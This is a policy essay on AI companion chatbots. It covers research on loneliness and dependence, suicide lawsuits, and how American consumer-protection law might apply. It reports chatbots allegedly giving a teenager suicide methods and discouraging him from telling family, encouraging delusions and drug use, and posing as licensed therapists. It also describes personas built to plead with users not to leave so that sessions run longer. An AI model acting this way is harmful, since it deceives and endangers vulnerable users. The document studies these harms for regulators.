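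That comparison may have favoured the human partners. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* notes that the paired students had briefly met face to face beforehand, and that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier sessions. A fellow student can also introduce someone to other people, but that is an advantage of human contact, not a flaw in the experiment.

The results are reasonably consistent with each other if companions relieve loneliness for a short time. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, too, the warm versions improved people's mood just after a conversation, but the improvement shrank over the month and did not lead to better health. An hour of relief on a bad evening still has value to a lonely person, but these trials offer little support for a provider that promises a lasting cure for loneliness.

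Some users report larger benefits than the averages suggest. For *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had dated AI companions. They described better wellbeing, fewer symptoms of mental disorders and new social skills, and some gained the confidence to wait for a human partner who would treat them well. Participants also compared the relationship to a drug they could not quit and said they had become less interested in dating people. Averaging results over hundreds of users in a trial could hide both these benefits and these harms.

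### Time taken from other people

Chatbots could displace human relationships in two ways. A companion might satisfy a need for closeness that would otherwise lead the user to seek out other people. People might also turn to any chatbot for small things, such as advice they would once have asked a colleague for, and so have less contact with each other.

At least one randomised trial directly tested whether a relationship with an AI companion takes time and energy away from human relationships. According to Chen and Hiniker, *Love, Actually?*, a 2026 trial by Jiang and colleagues on companion use and real-life romance, found that it does "for some populations". A rule for all users would need evidence about more than the groups most affected.

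Longer studies have been observational. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those more engaged with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. Both links were weak, with standardised coefficients of around 0.15. Multiplying the two gives an estimated loss of wellbeing from reduced human contact of 0.02 standard deviations, which few people would notice.

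The direction of the effect is also uncertain. The team measured time with other people only at the second survey, together with chatbot use and wellbeing, so it cannot tell whether companions replaced time with other people or whether participants who already had little of it turned to companions. Engagement at the first survey did not directly predict wellbeing a year later. Nearly two thirds of participants had dropped out by then, and heavier users were among those less likely to return. The researchers adjusted for this statistically but acknowledge that they could not correct for everything.

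Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over a year, so they could better judge whether chatbot use leads to loneliness or loneliness leads to chatbot use. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, more social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness later. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later change in connection. The second, less alarming result is easier to trust because it does not depend on the answer to one question.

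A trial by Zhao and colleagues supports the idea that people ask chatbots for small things they would otherwise ask other people for. The researchers randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to stop using it for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. Some participants described asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among those who answered a follow-up survey. Stopping for longer had no significant effect on overall wellbeing or emotional state.

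Participants knew which group they were in, and 26% of the one-day group did not finish the study, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Even so, the result complicates the case against companions in particular, because only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. If giving up a chatbot used mostly for practical tasks makes people less lonely, some of the isolation that critics blame on affectionate personas may come from chatbot use in general.

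Effects probably also differ a good deal between users. *The Rise of AI Companions* by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), an earlier survey of 1,131 adult Character.AI users, appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. Stanford HAI reports in *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) that wellbeing was lower among users who had few social contacts and sought emotional support from companions. This does not show that companions lowered their wellbeing, because people who are struggling may be the most likely to seek such support.

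The study covering the longest period, *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2026), combines interviews with an analysis of Reddit posts by Replika users over two years. Users described receiving support, but their posts also showed more signs of distress over time, according to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*. One of the researchers, Talayeh Aledavood, argues that an endlessly patient companion makes human relationships seem more demanding. "Over time, people stop reaching out," she said. However, people who post about their companion on Reddit are unlikely to be typical users.

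There is much less evidence on minors. None of these trials was designed to study children, and the Canadian trial of first-semester students comes closest. Surveys of teenagers record how often they use companions and what they think of them, which is weak evidence of whether companions help or harm them. Few ethics committees would let researchers give an affectionate companion to lonely 14-year-olds. Researchers could more easily justify asking teenagers who already use companions to stop for two weeks, as Zhao and colleagues did with adults.

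### When a provider changes the persona

Replika's removal of erotic roleplay in early 2023 let researchers study users who had lost something they valued. In *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues examined users' reactions and ran experiments to check their interpretation. Many users felt that their companion was no longer the same individual, and those who did were more likely to mourn the old version and think less of the new one. In a related survey, users said they felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend.

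Grief over a changed product is itself a harm and good evidence that the attachment was real, but it does not show that the attachment was bad for users before the change. The reactions also do not show how many users developed a lasting problem, since the people who post about such a change are likely to be the most upset.

Regulators' questions prompted the removal. A rule meant to protect users can cause the same kind of distress if the provider applies it overnight to existing relationships. Applying the rule first to new accounts, or giving existing users notice, might reduce the harm.

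### Deaths and what they can show

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies (the provider of Character.AI), its founders and Google that October. Her complaint alleges that he spent months in romantic and sexual conversations with the app's characters, withdrew from his ordinary life, and exchanged messages with one of them moments before he died. It also alleges that the company designed the characters to seem like real people and offered them to minors without adequate safeguards.

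The companies contested the claims, and a judge allowed most of them to proceed. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle. Families with similar cases in other states also agreed to settle. The parties did not disclose the terms. No court decided whether the app had caused Sewell's death, and a settlement is not an admission that it did.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. According to their complaint, he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it about wanting to die. They allege that it gave him information about methods, discouraged him from turning to his family and offered to help write a note. They also blame design choices, including memory and a humanlike, agreeable manner, for his reliance on it. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death, saying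 in its answer to the complaint that his suicidal thoughts had begun years earlier, that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use.

The conversation logs in such cases can prove, without any statistics, what the software wrote to a child in crisis and whether a safeguard worked. Once a company learns of such a conversation, it can no longer treat the risk as hypothetical.

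It is much harder to show that the product caused the death. Both boys had other things going on in their lives, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the chatbot. Individual cases also can't show how often companions contribute to suicide. Among many millions of users, some will die by suicide even if the product has no effect on them, and some who are alive might have died without it. Maples and colleagues, in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024), surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 3% reported that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. Those reports have the same weakness as the lawsuits, because they depend on a judgement about what would have happened without the chatbot.

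The trials also cannot settle whether companions cause rare, severe harm. If a companion caused a catastrophe for one user in 10,000, a trial with 2,000 participants would have about an 80% chance of having no such case, and researchers usually monitor participants and screen out those at high risk. An average effect close to zero therefore does not rule out rare but terrible outcomes. A regulator worried about suicide would need records from a very large number of users, or would have to act on the severity of the possible harm without knowing how common it is.

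### Why the evidence is scarce

Most of the conversations researchers would want to examine are private. Goutbeek points out that many harms from companions occur in such conversations, when people use companions in ways the provider did not intend, and that these harms affect some users far more than others. Researchers can ask users to share their logs, but only some agree. In the first Character.AI survey, 237 of the 1,131 participants provided conversations.

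Providers hold the complete logs, along with data on payments, cancellations and changes to the model. Outside researchers often do not know which version of a product they are studying. During the year-long study of Character.AI, the researchers could not find out whether the company had changed its models or moderation. Working with a provider solves some of these problems but creates conflicts of interest. Four of the ChatGPT trial's 11 authors worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

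Self-selection is the other persistent problem. People choose whether to use a companion, how much to use it and when to stop, and loneliness probably affects all three choices. Even the randomised trials depend on paid volunteers willing to chat on schedule. People in crisis, or reluctant to discuss an AI partner with a researcher, may be less likely to volunteer.

Goutbeek also identifies a legal obstacle to research in Europe. EU law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as treating a disease. He argues that studying the harms of companions in a clinical setting would cause the chatbots to be classified as medical devices, which in effect blocks the research that regulators need. The trials described above took place outside clinics and enrolled ordinary adults, so the obstacle seems to affect mainly studies of patients, for whom the lack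 of evidence matters most. A provider that tells regulators its app is not a treatment may have another reason to avoid clinical research, because sponsoring it could undermine that claim.

### What is known about particular features

Kirk and colleagues provide the best evidence that a persona's manner causes attachment, because the same underlying model produced both the warm and the cold versions. But their steering vector changed many features of that manner at once, so the trial cannot show whether simulated emotion, humour or claims of lived experience caused most of the attachment. It therefore offers limited support for a law that bans only one of them.

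The moderately warm version scored highest for engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship, while the warmest version put some people off. A rule against only the most extravagant declarations of love could therefore still allow the design that produced the most attachment. General-purpose chatbots are not far from that design in warmth. On the trial's scale, where 0 was the model's normal behaviour and 1 was the warmest version, the moderately warm version was at 0.5 and the median model released in 2025 was at about 0.28.

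Memory had little effect. Kirk and colleagues randomly gave some participants a chatbot with access to their earlier conversations. These participants clearly noticed that it remembered them and saw it as slightly more of a friend, but most other outcomes did not change. Warmth also made chatbots seem to remember their users. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a warm version rated it 13 points more personalised. Four weeks may be too short to judge memory, which becomes more valuable as a relationship continues, and users of real companions describe it as a reason for their attachment.

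Other experiments have varied how well a chatbot seems to understand emotions. PsyPost's *The hidden cost of artificial empathy* describes research, including an experiment with 350 university students, in which people who felt closer to the chatbot reported better mental health but less motivation to socialise in person. Less motivation may not mean that they socialised less, and participants in one condition only watched a video demonstration. Still, the finding raises the possibility that the same quality produces both the benefit and the harm, which would make it hard for a rule to remove the harm and keep the benefit.

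Users in the trial by Kirk and colleagues found the cold versions just as helpful as the warm ones and came to like them more over the month. If part of the comfort comes from having a patient listener, a companion might provide that part without claiming to be in love or afraid of being left. Nobody has yet tested this with people who use companions because they are lonely.

No comparable trials have tested notifications, affection scores, streaks or paid intimacy, even though providers choose these features most deliberately. For the example app, a regulator could cite experiments showing that a plea like the persona's keeps people talking a little longer and annoys many of them, but no study showing whether the locked photo leads lonely users to spend more than they can afford. The provider could find out by hiding the offer from a random group of users for a month, then using its own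 records to compare how much they spend and whether they stay with the same figures for other users.

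## Advertising that promises love, care or therapy

American law can forbid a deceptive advertisement even if the product has hurt nobody. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must show substantial injury to prove unfairness but not to prove deception, so the lack of trials measuring dependence and spending is less of an obstacle in a deception case.

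### The deception test

The FTC's (1983) policy statement sets out its test for deception, which requires a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead. The FTC does not have to find a customer who was actually misled. The meaning of an express claim is clear from its wording. The FTC can often work out an implied claim from the advertisement itself, but it sometimes needs outside evidence, such as a survey, of what consumers take the claim to mean.

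The FTC then asks how a consumer acting reasonably would understand the claim. A seller is not liable for every odd misreading, so a baker may sell "Danish pastry" made in America. But if reasonable people could read an ad in two ways and one is false, the seller is liable for the false reading. When a seller targets a particular group, the FTC takes the viewpoint of an ordinary member of that group. Its example is a cure marketed to terminally ill people, who may be especially open to exaggerated promises. The FTC would presumably judge a companionship ad aimed at lonely people the same way.

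The claim must also be material, meaning likely to affect what a consumer chooses or does. The FTC presumes this for express claims, and generally for claims about health, safety, cost or a product's central characteristics. It reasons that consumers are injured if they would have chosen differently without the deception, so injury and materiality are "different names for the same concept". By this reasoning, someone who subscribes to a companion app because of a deceptive claim is injured by doing so, regardless of how the app affects their state of mind.

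The FTC generally does not challenge puffery, meaning obvious exaggeration that ordinary consumers do not take seriously. Puffery is no defence if the context makes people take the words seriously. A company that advertised a television antenna as an "electronic miracle" lost with this defence because the phrase lent weight to its other, grossly exaggerated claims. Fine print is also an unreliable defence, because a seller who makes the first contact through a deceptive practice may break the law even if the buyer later learns the truth.

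One part of the policy favours providers. The FTC looks closely before bringing a case over a cheap product that people buy often and can easily judge, because a seller who lies about such a product loses repeat customers. Users can judge whether they enjoy a companion's conversation, but they cannot easily judge whether it has made them less lonely over a year, because they cannot know how they would have felt without it.

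### Claims that a provider must be able to support

The FTC's policy on advertising substantiation also requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for objective claims before publishing them. The FTC can therefore win a case by showing that the company lacked adequate evidence, without proving the claim false. For health claims, it expects scientific evidence, often from randomised trials.

The FTC begins its analysis by identifying the claims an advertisement makes. The table applies that step to some typical promises about companions.

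| Claim | Likely treatment | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| "Infinite memory" | Objective | A technical test of the app |
| "Reduces loneliness" | Objective, and related to health | Trials that the provider had before it ran the ad |
| "Licensed therapist" | Objective | A register of licences |
| "Cares about you" | Depends on what people take it to mean | A consumer survey and the provider's own documents |
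| "The best girlfriend in the universe" | Puffery | Nothing, because few people would take it literally |

A provider could probably support a modest claim about loneliness, such as "many people feel less lonely after a chat". De Freitas and colleagues found that effect in experiments, although a provider would need reason to think its app works like the one they tested. A promise of lasting relief is much harder to support, because the Canadian trial found a chatbot no better than a one-sentence journal. A provider can stay within the evidence by changing a few words.

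"Cares about you" has at least three plausible meanings. It could mean that the software has feelings, that the character behaves in a caring way, or that the company built the product with the user's welfare in mind. Most companions do behave in a caring way. Nobody can directly test whether the software has feelings, but the substantiation rule makes that less of a problem for the FTC, because a provider that made the claim would need a reasonable basis for it. Whether the company had the user's welfare in mind can be tested with ordinary evidence, such as internal messages. If they showed that the company kept a feature because it stopped people from leaving, while knowing that it upset them, they would be good evidence that the claim was false.

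The FTC has brought several cases over what companies said their AI could do. In joint comments to the agency, the advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) list cases about the accuracy of a tool for detecting AI-written text, a chatbot sold as a replacement for a lawyer, and how much buyers could expect to earn from a conversational AI product. None of these cases depended on emotional claims, but a promise to relieve loneliness is also a claim about what a product can do.

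### When the persona says "I love you"

A companion can make similar promises in conversation, where they are harder to classify as advertising. The FTC's (2016) policy on advertisements disguised as other content covers only commercial speech. To identify such speech, it refers to factors from a 1988 case against the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds, including whether a message refers to a specific product and its attributes, and whether the speaker has an economic motive.

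On those factors, "I love you" is more likely to count as advertising when it appears beside a price or a cancellation button than in ordinary conversation, where it mentions no product. The 1983 statement helps the FTC here because it covers sales practices and the whole "course of dealing" as well as written advertisements. It cites a case in which a sales representative misrepresented the purpose of the first contact with customers. A persona does something similar if the provider designed it to open with affection in order to sell a photo.

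The FTC would still have to show that the words are likely to mislead. Most adults who use a companion know that it is software, but some seem less sure what its affection means. One woman in Chen and Hiniker's study, for example, took her companion's memory for genuine care. A survey of current users would help a court more than either side's intuition, and it would need to cover what users believed when they paid.

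### Invented admirers

The nearest precedents come from dating sites that used fake profiles to sell memberships. The FTC (2014) brought its first case against an online dating service when it took action against JDI Dating, an English company with 18 websites. Users who set up a free profile immediately began to receive messages that seemed to come from interested people nearby, but they could not reply without buying a membership for $10 to $30 a month. Almost all the messages came from computer-generated profiles that the company called "Virtual Cupids". The only sign of this was a small "v" inside a "C" on the profile page.

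JDI agreed to pay $616,165 in redress. The order barred the company from misrepresenting material facts and required clear terms for renewal and cancellation. It allowed JDI to keep its virtual profiles if it clearly told potential members that they would receive messages from profiles that were not real people.

Staff at Ashley Madison, a site for people seeking affairs, created fake profiles. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2016), the site had 28,417 "engager profiles" in 2014, all but three of them female, made from the photographs and details of members who had been inactive for at least a year. The profiles sent winks, automated replies and stock messages to members who had no credits, and many of those members upgraded to reply. The complaint's count on this practice alleged a single misrepresentation, that the communications came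 from "actual women interested in communicating".

The FTC (2016) announced a settlement that prohibited these misrepresentations. The settlement also required a security programme because hackers had published the data of some 36 million users. The judgment was for $8.75 million, but the operators paid the FTC only $828,500 of it and paid the same amount to a group of states.

The FTC's case against Match Group, the owner of Match.com, involved false romantic interest from users rather than from the company. In its 2019 complaint, the FTC alleged that Match had emailed non-subscribers to say that someone was interested in them, even though its own systems had flagged the sender as a likely fraudster. The FTC counted nearly 500,000 subscriptions that people bought within a day of receiving such an advertisement. In 2022 a federal judge dismissed the claims about these messages under Section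 230, which protects online services from liability for content that others provide. Match settled the remaining claims in August 2025 for $14 million. The order covered the terms of a subscription guarantee, cancellation and billing disputes, and did not address false interest.

In September 2025 the FTC announced a case against Sendit, an app that lets teenagers collect anonymous messages from friends. The complaint alleges that the company itself sent some of the messages, including ones asking whether users had taken drugs or would "get with" the sender, and then offered to reveal who had sent them to anyone who bought a membership costing up to $9.99 a week. The complaint also alleges that Sendit collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent.

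All these cases concerned a false belief about a human being. A companion app that calls itself an AI does not create that belief, and the JDI order suggests that clear disclosure would have been enough even for a dating site. The precedents apply most directly to a provider whose persona denies being software, or whose ads imply that a real person is waiting. They also show that the FTC can base a case on money people paid because of a false emotional cue, without having to measure emotional harm.

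### The complaint against Replika

In January 2025 three American advocacy groups, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project, asked the FTC to investigate Luka, the maker of Replika. They alleged that its advertising misrepresented scientific studies, made health claims without adequate evidence and used testimonials from people who did not exist. They also said the product's design encouraged emotional dependence.

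The advertising allegations all fit the deception test well. A regulator can compare an ad with the study it cites and ask for the name of a satisfied customer. The allegation about dependence is much harder to prove and fits better under unfairness.

No public case against Luka appears to have followed. Anyone can file a complaint with the FTC, but the agency does not have to act on it or explain why it has not, and it usually keeps investigations confidential. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies to provide information about companion chatbots, but Luka was not among them. Two months later, Rauh and colleagues found that Replika's app-store description still promised better mental wellbeing.

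### Personas that pose as therapists

A claim to hold a professional licence is much easier to disprove than a claim to care. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes Character.AI characters that presented themselves as psychologists, therapists and doctors. Such a claim is express, false and about health, so the main dispute under the deception test would be whether users believed it. A provider can point to a disclaimer that everything characters say is fiction, and can argue that users write many of the characters.

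Several states have avoided that dispute by banning the representation itself. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that several of these laws prohibit providers from programming or permitting a chatbot to present itself as a mental health professional. Colorado's companion law also prohibits chatbots from being presented as other health care providers, dietitians or attorneys. Connecticut goes further for minors, barring providers from offering them a companion that could foreseeably offer mental health services, with narrow exceptions. At least eight further state laws, in Nevada, Utah, Illinois, Delaware, Maine, Tennessee, Rhode Island and Vermont, deal only with mental health chatbots.

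These bans are easy to enforce, since an investigator can ask a character whether it has a licence and save the answer. They are less effective against a persona that never mentions a licence but holds nightly conversations that feel like therapy.

### Suits by state attorneys general

State attorneys general enforce state consumer protection laws, most of which resemble Section 5, and have been more active than the FTC against chatbot providers. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026, alleging that the company had presented a dangerous product to children as safe. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. Calvert (2026) argues in *Why Regulate Chatbots* that Florida's suit, whether or not it succeeds, probably gives other plaintiffs a model to follow and shows legislators which problems might call for a statute.

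Eight more attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. They want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards for ChatGPT, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). Their central allegation is that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The complaints describe conversations in which the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, or either helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

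Suits of this kind raise some of the evidence problems that deception cases otherwise avoid. To prove that a promise of safety is false, a state has to show that the product is dangerous, or at least that the company knew of dangers it did not mention. The state can use conversation logs and internal test results to do this without a clinical trial. But the broader the promise, the more the two sides will argue about how often the product causes harm.

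Character.AI's bankruptcy shows a weakness in relying on providers' own promises. Two days after the company announced it in October 2026, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy court. The company had recently restricted minors' access to some features. According to the Illinois Attorney General, the states worried that these restrictions were incomplete, that nothing compelled the company to keep them, and that a future purchaser could reverse them. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026) adds that the chatbots had encouraged children to use illegal drugs and hide content from their parents.

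The states also worried about users' conversations, which have a market value and include what users wrote about their mental health and relationships. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to the court's approval. According to Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), users' data will move with the service, but the accounts and data of under-18s will not. The states investigated the company for about two years. A settlement with a court order in that time would have given them firmer commitments to enforce against a buyer, although its effect on a sale would depend on its terms.

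### The FTC's proposal on steering

In July 2026 the FTC proposed to treat some undisclosed design choices in AI systems as deception. The FTC (2026) presented the proposal as a response to companies that distort output for ideological ends. President Trump had already ordered the agency to issue a policy on state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". The main target was Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act.

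Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) reports the FTC's view that AI companies have told the public, expressly or by implication, that their products aim to give the best possible answer within technical limits. Under the proposed policy, a company would mislead users if it deliberately trained a model to favour another objective without telling them. Errors caused by technical limits would not count as misleading. A company could avoid liability by disclosing the objective prominently, and the more the objective departs from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure would have to be. The policy would not be binding, and the FTC does not appear to have issued a final version.

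In its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the FTC says a disclosure must make clear that a company is "prioritizing objectives different than those consumers requested or would otherwise expect". The FTC did not have companions in mind, but its reasoning could apply to them. Keeping a lonely person online for longer seems to be such an objective. Chai trained a model on whether users kept talking, and few users would guess that from an advertisement about friendship.

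The argument fits AI companions imperfectly because the supposed promise concerns accuracy. According to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy*, the FTC accepts intentionally inaccurate output in creative or entertainment settings when users ask for it. A provider would say that a persona's affection falls within that exception. The argument would be stronger against a provider that advertises care but trains its model to prolong sessions, because the FTC could then rely on a specific claim.

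Critics object to the theory's foundation. Sayyed (2026) argues that its account of implied claims departs from the 1983 statement, though he supports the distinction between deliberate steering and technical error. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF point out that the FTC cites no survey, study of consumer understanding or complaint data to show what people expect. This objection has some force, but under the 1983 statement the FTC can often identify an implied claim from the advertising itself, without outside evidence. The groups add that Section 5 covers what a company says about its product and does not let the agency judge the content of an expressive product.

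Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) supports the free speech objection by recalling that in 2004 the FTC declined to challenge Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced", because doing so would have meant evaluating the news itself. NCLC's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* objects instead that the FTC treats removing bias from an AI system as if it made the system less accurate.

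The three groups do support some disclosure. They think a law requiring companies to publish their system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model, might survive a constitutional challenge because the text already exists and its content is a matter of fact. Such a law would matter a good deal for companions, because users could check before subscribing whether a provider had instructed its persona to be jealous or to resist goodbyes. The prompts would not reveal habits that the model acquired in training.

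### The example app's slogan

The example app's slogan, "a partner who truly cares", is an express claim about the product's central characteristic, so the FTC could presume it is material. The parties would dispute what it means. The provider would call it puffery and argue that adults know software has no feelings. The word "truly" weakens that defence a little, as would evidence that the provider aimed the ad at lonely people.

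The FTC could test how people understand the ad by showing it to several hundred people from the target audience, showing a similar group a version without the slogan, and asking both groups what the company promises. If many more people in the first group said that the partner has real feelings, the provider would need a reasonable basis for that claim, and it is hard to see what that would be. If they said instead that the app puts users' welfare first, the FTC would want to see the persona's instructions, the training labels and any internal tests of the persona's plea when users say goodbye.

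The slogan alone would probably make a weak case. The case would be reasonably strong if the FTC also had a good survey and documents showing that the provider kept the plea because it delayed users' departures. If the ad also said "proven to reduce loneliness", the FTC could ask for the trial supporting that claim. The FTC would not need to show in any of these versions that a user became dependent, lost sleep or withdrew from friends. The remedy would be correspondingly narrow, since the provider could probably comply by dropping the slogan and keeping the plea.

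## Manipulative design under American unfairness law

A case against the example app's plea itself needs a legal basis other than deception. Section 5's ban on unfair practices covers conduct as well as claims, and the FTC can use it even if the provider has told users nothing false.

### The three-part test

Under Section 5(n) of the FTC Act (15 U.S.C. 45(n)), the FTC may call a practice unfair only if it "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers", consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The FTC may use established public policy as supporting evidence but not as the main basis for its decision.

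Congress took the test from a 1980 FTC policy statement. Under that statement, substantial injury usually means lost money or an unwarranted risk to health or safety. A small loss to many people can qualify, as can a significant risk of concrete harm, but trivial or speculative harm does not.

The FTC normally expects people to avoid injury by comparing products and rejecting the bad ones. It steps in when a seller "unreasonably creates or takes advantage of an obstacle" to free choice, for example by hiding prices or coercing buyers. The statement cites a case against the Arthur Murray dance studios, where teams of salesmen used emotional pressure and would not let customers leave the room until they signed a contract. It also mentions undue influence over highly susceptible people, such as cancer patients offered false cures. Because undue influence is hard to define, the FTC limited itself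 in such cases to coercive practices that cause significant injury.

Under the third part, the FTC weighs the injury against the practice's benefits. It also considers the burdens of a remedy, including any loss of innovation.

Howard Beales, then head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, reviewed several unfairness cases in a 2003 paper published by the FTC. His 2004 paper *Advertising to Kids and the FTC* describes others that involved children. The table lists five cases from the 1980 statement and his two papers.

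| Case | Practice | Injury | Why consumers could not avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holland Furnace (1961) | Servicemen took furnaces apart and refused to reassemble them without a sale | Unwanted purchases | They needed a working furnace |
| International Harvester (1984) | The company did not warn that hot fuel could spray from its tractors | Rare but serious accidents | They had no other way to learn of the risk |
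| Orkin (1986) | The company raised the fixed fee in 207,000 lifetime pest-control contracts | About $7 a year each, over $7.5 million in total | They had already signed |
| Paid phone lines (1991–92) | Television ads told children to call characters such as Popeye and Santa Claus | Charges of about $2 for the first minute and 45 cents for each further minute | Parents could not decline or control the charges |
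| Zuccarini (2001) | Websites opened new windows whenever users closed one | Up to 20 minutes of lost time, or lost work | Turning off the computer was the only quick way out |

In International Harvester, the FTC found no deception, but it did find unfairness despite an accident rate below 0.001%, because the injuries were severe and a warning would have cost little. A regulator would therefore not have to show that a companion harms the average user. It would still have to show that the product caused the rare injury, which is the hardest point to prove in the suicide cases.

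### When emotional harm counts

Under the 1980 statement, emotional harm does not ordinarily count as substantial injury. The FTC did not want to ban advertisements just because they offended some viewers. A footnote leaves open the possibility that emotional harm could count in an extreme case where tangible injury is also clear, and compares this with the law against harassing late-night calls by debt collectors.

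Later cases have gone somewhat further, though usually when people suffered another harm besides distress. In 2018 the FTC and Nevada won a judgment of about $2 million against the operators of MyEx.com, a website that posted intimate pictures of people without their consent and charged some of them for removal. The victims lost their privacy and faced harassment as well as humiliation.

Courts may also accept a loss of privacy as an injury in its own right. *Misinterpreting Section 5(n) of the FTC Act* (2024) discusses the Kochava case, in which the FTC sued a data broker that sold phone location data. A federal judge dismissed the first complaint in 2023 because the FTC had not alleged a serious enough injury or risk, but allowed an amended version to proceed in 2024.

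The case most similar to those AI companions might raise may be the one against NGL, an app for sending anonymous messages. In July 2024 the FTC and the Los Angeles District Attorney alleged that its operators had sent users fake messages, made false claims about AI moderation, and unfairly marketed the app to children and teenagers despite the danger of bullying. The operators agreed to pay $5 million and to stop offering anonymous messaging apps to anyone under 18. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and later its chairman, supported the case but wrote that marketing such an app to teenagers would not always be unfair. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the emotional effects of bullying were enough to support the unfairness claim.

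None of these cases involved attachment to a product or sadness about leaving it. The FTC could cite them to show that injury need not be financial, but they do not establish that dependence on a chatbot is an injury.

### The 1978 proposal on children's advertising

The test is narrow because the FTC once used a much looser one. In 1964 it listed three considerations: whether a practice offended public policy, whether it was immoral or unscrupulous, and whether it injured consumers. After the Supreme Court quoted the list with apparent approval in 1972, the FTC concluded that any one of them could be enough to make a practice unfair.

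The FTC's most ambitious use of this power was a 1978 proposal to restrict television advertising to children. Westen (2006), the official in charge of it, recalls the episode in *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children*. The proposal would have banned all television ads to children too young to understand the purpose of advertising, banned ads to children aged about 8 to 11 for the sugary foods worst for teeth, and required advertisers of other sugary products to pay for nutritional messages.

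One psychologist told Westen's team that a very young child might understand a Frosted Flakes advertisement as "I'm Tony the Tiger, and I love you." To the child, the tiger would be a friend who wanted them to eat the cereal to grow strong. FTC staff eventually concluded that children aged six and under could not understand or evaluate advertising's persuasive purpose.

In *The "Kid-Vid" Crusade*, Foote and Mnookin (1980) criticised the FTC for relying mainly on unfairness, which had few precedents, instead of the better established law of deception. Industries raised $16 million to fight the proposal, according to Westen, and even the *Washington Post* accused the FTC of trying to become a "great national nanny". In 1980 Congress let the agency's funding lapse, briefly shutting it down. Congress also barred the FTC from using unfairness to adopt a rule in that proceeding or any "substantially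 similar" one. The restriction remains in the text on govinfo.

The FTC adopted its narrower policy statement that December and ended the proceeding in 1981, after receiving about 60,000 pages of written comments. In 1994 Congress wrote the three-part test into the Act and limited public policy to supporting evidence.

Politics aside, the staff had not found a workable remedy, because young children watched the same programmes as everyone else. They made up half the audience of only one programme, *Captain Kangaroo*. A threshold for their share of the audience low enough to cover Saturday morning television would have affected programmes whose viewers were more than 80% older children and adults. The staff also lacked evidence that soft drink advertisements changed children's attitudes to nutrition over the long term.

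The first problem is smaller for companions, because a provider that knows a user's age can change what that account receives without affecting others. Proving long-term effects is about as hard. The 1980 restriction seems to be a limited obstacle, because it applies to rules on children's advertising and not to individual cases. It probably wouldn't cover a rule on how a persona responds to a goodbye, but it might cover a rule against personas that sell things to children.

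### Unwanted charges at Epic and Amazon

*Bringing Dark Patterns to Light*, a September 2022 FTC staff report, divides dark patterns, or manipulative interface designs, into those that create false beliefs, hide important information, lead to unauthorised charges, or undermine privacy choices. An appendix lists nagging, shaming people who decline an offer, and automatically playing another video. These tactics are closer to an AI companion's plea, but the report is not binding, and the FTC's largest cases since then have concerned payments.

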